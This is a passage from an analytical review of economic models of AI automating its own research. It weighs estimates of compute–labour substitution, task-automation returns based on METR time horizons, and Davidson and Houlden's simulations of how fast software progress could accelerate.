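| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

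They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate is on the other side of 1. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be just above 1. The difference would hardly matter for a long time, because with equal weights and a σ of 0.89, the ceiling is about 300 times the starting effort. Still, the finding that raw compute and labour are strong substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of compute.

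The estimates of research compute are the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they multiplied each company's training compute by one third in every year, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. One critic calculated that Whitfill and Wu's figures put OpenAI's spending on research compute for 2023 and 2024 at around $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion in every year would change only the constant in the equation, but an error that grew or shrank along with relative prices would bias σ.

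The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version. If X is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so Whitfill and Wu are using data that assume a constant number of experiments to estimate how companies respond to their price. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

They nevertheless see one point in favour of the second version. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ about the same, but σ fell from 2.58 to below zero. That is a good reason to distrust the first version, but the second could still be wrong, because adding a variable to a model that has other errors can make the estimate worse. Both researchers later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

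### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The two versions differ on whether a bigger leading model requires bigger experiments. Davidson has argued against a large correction to r on the grounds that it does. If only near-frontier experiments count, and the ratio of research compute to training compute stayed about the same, then researchers could run no more useful experiments in 2024 than ten years earlier. In that case, growth in computing power explains none of the past gains in software, and r needs no correction if that growth stops.

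The effect on the Cobb-Douglas calculation is large. With the number of experiments constant in the past as well as the future, the steady-growth formula gives

(1 − s) · r = growth of software / growth of labour = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29

using the figures for language models and OpenAI's staff. This is above the threshold, compared with 0.32 when all research compute counts.

Someone who believes that experiments must keep up with the frontier therefore can't also make the full two-thirds cut to r. They can still argue that σ is close to 0, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, but that is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement in software. If labour and experiments were perfect complements and the number of experiments didn't grow, the thousands of people AI companies hired would have contributed nothing to software. Software could then have kept improving at a steady rate only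 if ideas were not getting harder to find. More likely, either σ is well above 0 or the number of useful experiments did grow, but nobody can tell which without a record of research compute.

A thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose staff think ten times as slowly supports the same conclusion. If σ were close to 0, most of the company's chips would stand idle because the staff couldn't write code fast enough to use them, and it would gain nothing from buying more. That seems too extreme. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the company would progress about a quarter as fast as OpenAI, and compute would still account for 28 per cent of the contribution to its research effort. This makes near-perfect complements look implausible, but it is no argument against a moderate bottleneck.

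Davidson's own view lies between the two versions. He suggests that the usefulness of an experiment might depend partly on its absolute size and partly on its size relative to the frontier:

usefulness = a · ln(experiment compute / frontier training compute) + b · ln(experiment compute)

Researchers may still answer some questions as well as before with experiments the size of GPT-2. The larger b is relative to a, the larger the share of past progress that came from chips, and the more r has to fall.

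### Getting more from the same chips

Better software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that if an algorithm could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the strongest version of this argument, doubling A doubles both the effective compute for experiments and the number of AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, so E is again proportional to A, and the condition for acceleration returns to r > 1 whatever the value of σ.

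Whitfill accepted the logic in a discussion of his paper and extended it to the case where experiments and AI researchers become more efficient at different rates. If labour and compute are complements, the input that improves more slowly determines the outcome, so returns must exceed 1 for both kinds of efficiency. He said this had changed his mind about how much the bottleneck matters. The two kinds of efficiency could well differ, since experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly run on models that are already trained.

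The argument also requires developers to stop enlarging their best models. As Whitfill and Wu note, an algorithm that makes each experiment go twice as far also makes the leading model twice as large in effective terms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that developers could hold their best models' ability fixed for a time, train models of that ability with less and less compute, and later use the resulting enormous AI workforce to build something better. This is possible, but until then the AI researchers would become more numerous but not more capable. And if large gains appear only at large scale, as the LSTM experiments suggest, small experiments may not become more efficient as quickly as frontier training does.

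Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate the results to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a constant ability to extrapolate affects neither the estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. Extrapolation would matter only if AI researchers kept getting better at it.

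Predicting how well a known method will work at a larger scale is also easier than finding out whether a new one will still help there. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a test of three innovations of the first kind: LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range; RoPE, which encodes word order; and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the Transformer's main calculations. Together they gave a small model the equivalent of about 3.5 times as much compute. Innovations that depend on scale can give the equivalent of 10 to 50 times as much or more, and small experiments could miss them.

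At least one discovery from very small experiments has carried over to larger training runs. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where a full training run now takes less than two minutes. Developers have since adopted it widely, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR also warns that it may take millions of dollars of compute to learn how well a new pre-training method performs at the frontier. It expects work on post-training and on running models efficiently to be cheaper to check.

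Eth and Davidson hope that research would shift towards work that needs less computing power, such as prompting and scaffolding. More speculatively, they suggest that AI researchers might abandon machine learning and design systems by hand, without training. Nobody has made that approach competitive with machine learning, so it adds little to the case for an explosion.

Abundant labour could also make each experiment more valuable. AI systems could check every experiment for bugs before it ran, choose the most promising ones, stop a run as soon as the result was clear, and compare its findings with those of every earlier experiment. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought these methods could extract significantly more insight from limited compute. They stressed that they were unsure, but guessed that abundant AI labour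 would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Treating those figures as ceilings in the CES model with equal weights gives a ρ between −1 and −0.23, so these researchers expected compute to be a real bottleneck even with better experiments.

Today's AI agents don't economise on experiments. In July 2026, METR reported six expensive runs in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training, with constant access to a cluster of chips. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The changes made by the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, gave no improvement when METR retested them, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated that even the best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000. METR attributes much of the spending to its own setup, which gave the agents little reason to save compute. The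 runs can't be used to estimate σ because METR didn't vary the compute budget.

### Measuring the bottleneck directly

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed replacing these indirect arguments with experiments. In one design, an organisation would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improved a piece of software. Random assignment would remove the main problem with company data, which is that companies buy more compute while also hiring more people, training larger models and learning new methods. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress as the rest, the bottleneck would be weak.

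A second kind of experiment would test whether algorithms that worked in small training runs also work in larger ones. If most of them did, small experiments would be a good substitute for large ones. But a test at the frontier needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to make progress on the debate, but they don't expect them to settle it. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to check existing records to see whether most software advances have come from the laboratories with the most compute.

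Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a trial with random amounts of labour and compute as something for laboratories to do. The only evidence it gave on substitution between the two was Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimate. It acknowledged that such a trial would be expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers. This would be cheaper and closer to the situation in question, but agents that waste compute, as METR's did, could make the bottleneck look worse than it is.

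The cheapest study it suggests is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The answers would give a useful estimate of the weight s but would reveal little about σ. In the equal-weights example, doubling labour raises effort by 41 per cent if σ is 1 and by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4, a difference too small for managers to detect. A tenfold increase in labour raises effort by 216 per cent and 145 per cent respectively. An informative trial would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of ten or more, and last long enough for researchers to adapt how they work.

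## Adjusting for new abilities and for tasks AI cannot yet do

Holding the stock of chips fixed lowers r, but counting new abilities would raise it. Most estimates leave these abilities out because they rely on efficiency figures, which compare the compute needed to do what older systems could already do. Eth and Davidson give ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI made GPT-3.5 much more useful by training it to hold an informative conversation and giving it a simple interface, but nobody knows how many doublings of software the change was worth.

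Tasks that AI can't yet do have the opposite effect, because people have to do them, which may slow the rest of the research. Both effects are hard to measure.

### How much new abilities might add

Eth and Davidson adjust r upward twice. They allow up to a doubling for gains that multiply with training efficiency and consider a further doubling plausible for new abilities. If r started at 1, both adjustments in full would raise it to 4.

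The first adjustment raises r, because when two kinds of improvement multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that every 8 months, training efficiency doubles and separate improvements, such as better fine-tuning, double the amount of research each trained model does. Software as a whole then doubles every 4 months, and r is twice the value calculated from training efficiency alone.

It is much less clear that these other gains are as large as the gains in training. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the number of tokens a dollar buys, at a fixed level of performance, doubled about every 3.6 months from November 2021. Some of that increase came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. For both kinds of efficiency, Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of 6 months, which is roughly midway between 3.6 months and the 8 months for training, and only a third faster than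 the rate for training.

The evidence on new abilities is mostly about their usefulness. Eth and Davidson argue that AI became economically important over the past decade mainly because it could do new things, and much less because old things got cheaper. They add that the biggest software advances in language models look more like gains in ability than in efficiency. One example is fine-tuning with human feedback, which turned programs that imitate internet text into assistants.

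This makes an upward adjustment reasonable, but it doesn't show that the right factor is 2. Economic value is a poor measure of how much an AI system adds to research. Many new abilities came from larger training runs, which a software-only explosion rules out. Developers can also use a saving in training compute to build a larger model, so counting both the saving and the larger model's abilities would count the same improvement twice.

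### Many weak researchers and a few strong ones

The standard model treats better software as equivalent to more AI researchers of unchanged ability. Ho and Whitfill object that people who imagine an intelligence explosion picture AI getting smarter, while the models mostly describe it becoming more numerous. They point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

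Tadepalli makes the same objection about people. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers, however capable, help only as far as they can split up the work and combine the results. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative to the Jones law, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which a sudden jump in research effort achieves little until the software itself has improved. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate.

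Ho and Whitfill don't claim that this objection always lowers r. A small gain in intelligence might be worth many extra researchers, which would raise r. But if analysts measured the output of research as intelligence instead of efficiency, they might find that output had grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

However, the threshold for r also depends on how progress is measured, as it does for training efficiency. If intelligence doubles once for every two doublings of efficiency, r is half as large. But the threshold is also half as large if each doubling of intelligence is worth two doublings of the number of researchers. An explosion is less likely only if a given gain in intelligence adds less to research than the standard model assumes, and nobody has good data on how much it adds.

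### A model with separate tasks

Tadepalli partly avoids this problem by treating AI research as a collection of tasks instead of a single quantity of labour. A weak model can't do some of the tasks at all, however many copies a company runs. The model works like this:

1. Research requires many different tasks. They are complements, so progress on some can't fully make up for neglect of others.
2. A fixed number of people, L, can do any of the tasks. AI can do only a share of them, α, the automated share.
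3. On the automated tasks, each unit of compute does ν units of work. This is efficiency. A fixed stock of compute, Z, therefore supplies X = ν · Z units of AI labour.
4. The developer assigns people and compute to tasks in the way that produces the most research.
5. Better AI technology raises both ν and α.

As long as AI labour is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do, people work only on the remaining tasks, and total research effort is

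E = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and it is below 1. It is a different quantity from the elasticity between labour and experiment compute, though the mathematics is similar.

Effort has two ceilings in this model. However efficient AI becomes, effort can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

because people still have to do the remaining tasks. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

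| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

When σ is 0, automating half the tasks at most doubles research output, because people can spend twice as long on each remaining task. With a higher σ, extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the limited work on the rest.

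The other ceiling is L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour. If the available AI labour equals the work of the human staff, research can be at most twice what people would achieve alone. This holds even if AI can do nearly everything, because each newly automated task only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

An explosion therefore needs both ceilings to rise. In the equations for this, A stands for the general level of AI technology, of which efficiency is only one aspect:

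ν = constant × A^η  and  1 − α = A^(−μ)

The exponents η and μ describe how quickly efficiency rises and how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks as technology improves. The first ceiling then rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), while the second eventually rises in proportion to A^η. Effort follows whichever rises more slowly. Putting each into the Jones law gives a separate measure of returns:

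efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1, and the lower of the two determines how sharply it accelerates. Even very high capability returns can't make up for efficiency returns of 0.9. The number of AI researchers would grow too slowly to offset ideas getting harder to find, however many kinds of work those researchers could do.

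In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but an explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough that the remaining human work no longer seriously limits progress. This condition is easier to study today than one that requires fully automated research, because analysts can already observe how fast automation is advancing.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

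Like r, each measure of returns is a ratio of growth rates if past growth was steady. With Tadepalli's rates for software and laboratory staff,

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that an explosion requires.

The capability calculation depends on how fast the human-only share of research shrinks, which nobody has measured directly. Anthropic's staff have come closest, by sorting the company's AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the time people spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic published only the totals.

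Tadepalli instead uses METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. If AI can do every research task up to that length and none longer, the automated share is the share of working hours spent on those tasks.

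To turn a longer horizon into a larger automated share, one also has to know how research hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution:

share of hours in tasks longer than T = constant × T^(−k)

Each doubling of the horizon then removes the same proportion of the remaining human work. Tadepalli's central value for k is 1.31, so each doubling leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40 per cent, of that work.

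The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, or 1.93 log points per year.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth came from software, and the rest came from more training compute, which would stop growing. The software part is 0.46 × 1.93 = 0.89.
3. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which software alone shrinks the human-only share: 1.31 × 0.89 = 1.16.
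4. Dividing by (1 − σ) times the growth of research effort gives the capability returns.

With σ at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, the full formula is

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus raises the ceiling that human work sets on research effort by a factor of about 11. Actual effort would grow much less, because it also depends on the supply of AI labour.

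### How well the capability figure holds up

The figure of 3.45 seems well above the threshold, but some of its inputs are uncertain. The table shows how the figure changes when one or two inputs vary and the others stay at their central values.

| Change | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Time horizon doubles every 196 days, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 | 2.3 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.4 |
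| σ = 0 | 1.3 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.5 |

The estimate of k is based on very little data. Tadepalli used 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and only 15 of them took more than four hours. Fitting the curve from one hour upward instead of four lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, whereas a true Pareto tail would give about the same k from either starting point.

A cruder check supports the same conclusion. In these 96 tasks, 74 per cent of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours, and 37 per cent are in tasks longer than eight. Doubling the horizon from four to eight hours therefore halves the remaining work, which implies a k of 1.

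The sample also stops at 18.5 hours, because METR has mostly estimated the lengths of its longest tasks instead of timing them. Research projects can last for months, so leaving out very long tasks makes the remaining human work seem to run out sooner than it would, and k is probably too high.

Two other collections of tasks give only weak support for the central value. Tadepalli gets a k of 1.87 from a METR study of experienced programmers, but METR had asked them to submit work that would take no more than two hours. He gets 1.34 from GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest of which takes 605 hours. That figure describes the share of tasks above a given length, but his model requires the share of hours. In an exact Pareto distribution, switching from tasks to hours lowers k by 1, to 0.34, which would put the capability returns at about 0.9, below the threshold.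 GDPval therefore can't count as evidence for a k of 1.3, though 0.34 isn't a good estimate either, because the fit depends on only two published points and most of the tasks have nothing to do with AI research.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to what AI can do. METR says its tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, unlike much real work. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete some AI research tasks that take experts days, while GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. Choosing which experiment to run next, for example, might take a person ten minutes and still be among the last tasks that AI can do well.

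Anthropic's published totals allow a rough comparison. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 per cent, or about 0.7 log points per year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of about 2.5 log points per year, before he removes the part due to compute. If the slower rate were typical and software accounted for 46 per cent of it, the capability returns would be just under 1. The data cover only five months of one company's ratings of its own work, and a company may take time to hand over tasks that AI can already do. The early stages of automation may also not follow the Pareto pattern, which applies only to long tasks. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it doesn't show capability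 returns far above the threshold.

No one has estimated σ for AI research tasks. Existing models of AI and economic growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which economists based on how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. Even with perfect complements (σ = 0), the capability returns would be above 1 if the other inputs were right.

### The simulation

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each of the six inputs at random from a range of plausible values, calculated both measures of returns, and repeated this 200,000 times.

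| | Central calculation | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws, a figure that reflects the chosen ranges and is not the probability of an explosion. Only the capability condition holds in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The median capability returns are well below 3.45 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above.

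Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so efficiency is usually what prevents an explosion. Its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The growth of research effort accounts for another 11 per cent of the variance, and no other single input accounts for more than 2 per cent.

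The finding that efficiency matters most depends partly on the ranges used in the simulation, where the lowest k is 0.52. If k could be closer to 0.34, the capability condition would fail more often and k would matter more.

The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points per year, has a similar weakness. Tadepalli set its width by averaging the uncertainty reported for each of his four estimates, which ignores how much the estimates differ. One of them, the scale-independent figure of 0.09, is far below the range and probably too low. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights would raise the average to 1.08, which gives efficiency returns of 1.26. Using only the estimate from inference prices, which is closest to what the model requires, would give returns of 1.36.

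The estimate depends even more on which staff are counted. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points, much more slowly than staff at the leading laboratories. Dividing by that rate would give efficiency returns of about 4.4. The simulation doesn't include a rate this low, because his range for the growth of effort starts at 0.64.

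### What the task model leaves out

Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute, so if experiments are a bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than the simulation suggests. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, so even a small reduction would put them below the threshold.

The objection about copies and quality also still partly applies. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats doing better work as interchangeable with doing the same work using fewer resources. An AI system that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task. But his efficiency data mostly measure the resources needed to reach a fixed score, so they could omit gains beyond the best human work. The model therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, and this omission makes an explosion look less likely.

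### Automating hardware research as well

Fast automation can also overcome bottlenecks in a broader model that includes hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues including the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, describes a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. A second, economic loop arises because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

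This condition can hold even if no sector could sustain an explosion alone. If software's own returns were slightly below 1, progress would slow down in a software-only scenario. But if better software also led to more and better chips, the number of AI researchers could keep growing quickly enough for progress to accelerate. In Tadepalli's terms, a growing stock of chips would raise the supply of AI labour even if efficiency didn't improve, which would relax the condition most likely to fail.

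Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. They find that the conclusion holds despite the tasks AI can't yet do, if automation advances fast enough.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect such tasks to matter more. They argue that "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, would restrain explosive growth. Their view is compatible in principle with that of Davidson and colleagues. The tasks AI cannot do would set a permanent ceiling if they stayed at, say, 10 per cent of the total, but the ceiling would keep rising if their share kept shrinking quickly. The disagreement is about how fast AI will take over the last tasks, and past automation may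 be a poor guide because earlier machines took over tasks slowly.

Chan and colleagues treat the result as indirect evidence that unautomated tasks need not prevent an explosion. The result is weaker evidence for a software-only explosion because it depends on automating hardware research too, and new chips take years to design and make. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report such data.

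## Working out how fast and how far progress would run

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI has taken over the research, but not how fast progress is at that moment or how long it can last. A forecast therefore also needs the initial speed-up from full automation and the distance to the limits of software, which is how much better software could get on the same chips.

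### Three cases with the same start

If software takes one month to double just after full automation, the rule for successive doublings gives the length of each later doubling. The rule depends on r and on p, which describes how strongly the pace of research responds to a sudden increase in cognitive labour.

| r | Next doubling compared with the last, if p = 1 | Result if p = 1 | Result if p = 0.3 |
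|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 doublings in 9.9 months | 8 doublings in 11.2 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Infinite after 9.2 months | Infinite after 29 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | Infinite after 3.6 months | Infinite after 10.7 months |

A low p makes the pace change more gradually, which leads to more progress when the pace is slowing and less when it is accelerating. All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that took two weeks, they would be about half as long.

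Software can't become infinitely good, so r has to fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is 40 doublings away (about a trillion-fold improvement), p stays at 1 and r starts at 1.2, then r drops below 1 after 7 doublings and the pace never exceeds 1.6 times its starting value, though software still improves about 33,000-fold in the first year. If r instead starts at 1.9, it stays above 1 for 19 doublings, which take less than four months, and by then each doubling takes about 14 hours.

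Nobody knows whether r would fall this way. Davidson and Houlden say it might drop much sooner, perhaps because large gains need huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't support. It might also stay near its starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### The jump at the start

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones, and the initial speed-up would be very different in the two cases. Davidson and Houlden settle on a definition in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour grows 900-fold. They then collect estimates of how much faster software would improve:

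| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked about the total effect | 10 |
| The same five, asked about each kind of gain separately | 28 |
| Interviews about how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow researchers down | 21 |
| A list of specific gains, for AI that matches the best human programmers | 5 |
| The same list, for AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 |
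| A simple economic model | 15 |

The interviews and the list of gains come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The economic model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and sets λ at 0.6. It treats the two changes separately, because running more researchers in parallel leads to duplication and having each one think faster doesn't:

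speed-up = 30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8. They set the middle value below most of the estimates because weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

This is sensible, but the estimates are mostly guesses by a few researchers about a situation none of them has seen. The economic model also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute. In the earlier example, where research effort can rise to at most 5.7 times its starting level, 900 times the labour raises it to only 4.8 times. That would be a large jump, but effort could then grow by less than a fifth before reaching the ceiling.

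### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. They cite an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and they assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. Both numbers are uncertain, so they allow for a gap anywhere from 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

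They then guess how far human learning itself falls short of the best possible:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 |
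| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying these together gives a range of 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10^10, because 10^14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 10^6 and 10^16. Effective compute, which combines growth in training compute and software efficiency, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden equate this range with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

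The biggest factor in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling rule of about 20 tokens of data per parameter to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but experiences only about 10^9 seconds in 30 years, which is far too little data by this rule. But the rule describes Transformers, and a brain may follow a completely different rule. The other factors are guesses with little evidence behind them. Davidson and Houlden also point out that the gains would be much larger than any on record, since the best-documented case is a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years. They call this input a "massive remaining uncertainty".

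### Combining the inputs in a simulation

Davidson and Houlden's model is the Jones law with a Cobb-Douglas mixture of labour and experiment compute. Compute stays fixed, and labour grows in proportion to software. The calculation starts with the length of the first doubling, then applies the doubling rule repeatedly, lowering r slightly each time.

The estimate of the first doubling time starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. This is shortened to 6 months to include post-training, and then to 3 months because a more capable model is worth more than the same model running in more copies. Dividing 3 months by the middle speed-up of 8 gives a first doubling time of about 11 days.

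The simulation draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

All distances within the range are equally likely. The other three inputs follow log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

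Davidson and Houlden reach their middle value of r by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it, because experiments with small models and studies of human productivity suggest that a gain in training efficiency is worth about twice as much when it goes into making a model more capable. Multiplying by 1.45 for post-training gives 4, and deductions for a fixed stock of chips lower this to 1.7. They then subtract 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Only the 1.4 is estimated from data on research effort and progress. The adjustments rely on scattered evidence and a lot of judgement, and Davidson and Houlden simply set the ends of the range at a third of the middle value and three times it.

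Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They assume that software accounted for half of recent progress and growth in compute for the other half, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace.

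| Outcome | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Feedback has little net effect on the one-year probabilities, because it raises total progress in some draws and lowers it in others, and the two effects nearly cancel. Without feedback, software would keep its initial speed for the year, so an initial speed-up of 6 would give three years of overall progress and a speed-up of 20 would give ten. Under the chosen range, the chance of a speed-up above 6 is 60 per cent, and the chance of one above 20 is 17 per cent. The full simulation, which includes feedback, puts the chances of exceeding three and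 ten years of progress at 57 and 18 per cent. Anyone who doubts the range for the initial speed-up therefore has as much reason to doubt the one-year probabilities, even if they accept the rest of the model.

Feedback matters more over four months. At a constant speed, three years of progress in four months would require a speed-up of 18, which has a 21 per cent chance, and ten years would require a speed-up of 60, which is outside the range. The simulation gives a 41 per cent chance of three years of progress and a 12 per cent chance of ten. These chances are higher because progress accelerates sharply in some draws.

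The estimated chance that progress accelerates at all depends even more directly on an assumption, the range chosen for r. Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60 per cent, and measured on a logarithmic scale, 58 per cent of their range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The version with a gradual start addresses the worry that weaker AI systems will use up the easy improvements first. The boost from AI starts at 10 per cent and takes five years to reach its full size. Because the simulation begins earlier, when software is further from its limits, Davidson and Houlden raise the middle value of r to 1.7 and the distance to the limits to 14 years. Despite the gradual start, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 per cent, which they think is probably due to these higher inputs.

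All three versions assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. The main model and the version with retraining also keep compute fixed throughout, which makes progress slower than it would be if companies kept adding chips. In the version with a gradual start, compute grows for the first five years and then stops. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact figures. Their main conclusion is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless AI research produces a fundamentally new approach.

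### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation in their supplementary material. They ask how long software would take to reach ten times today's pace if r stayed constant and neither compute nor data ran short. They don't include an initial speed-up, so progress starts at its current pace:

1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
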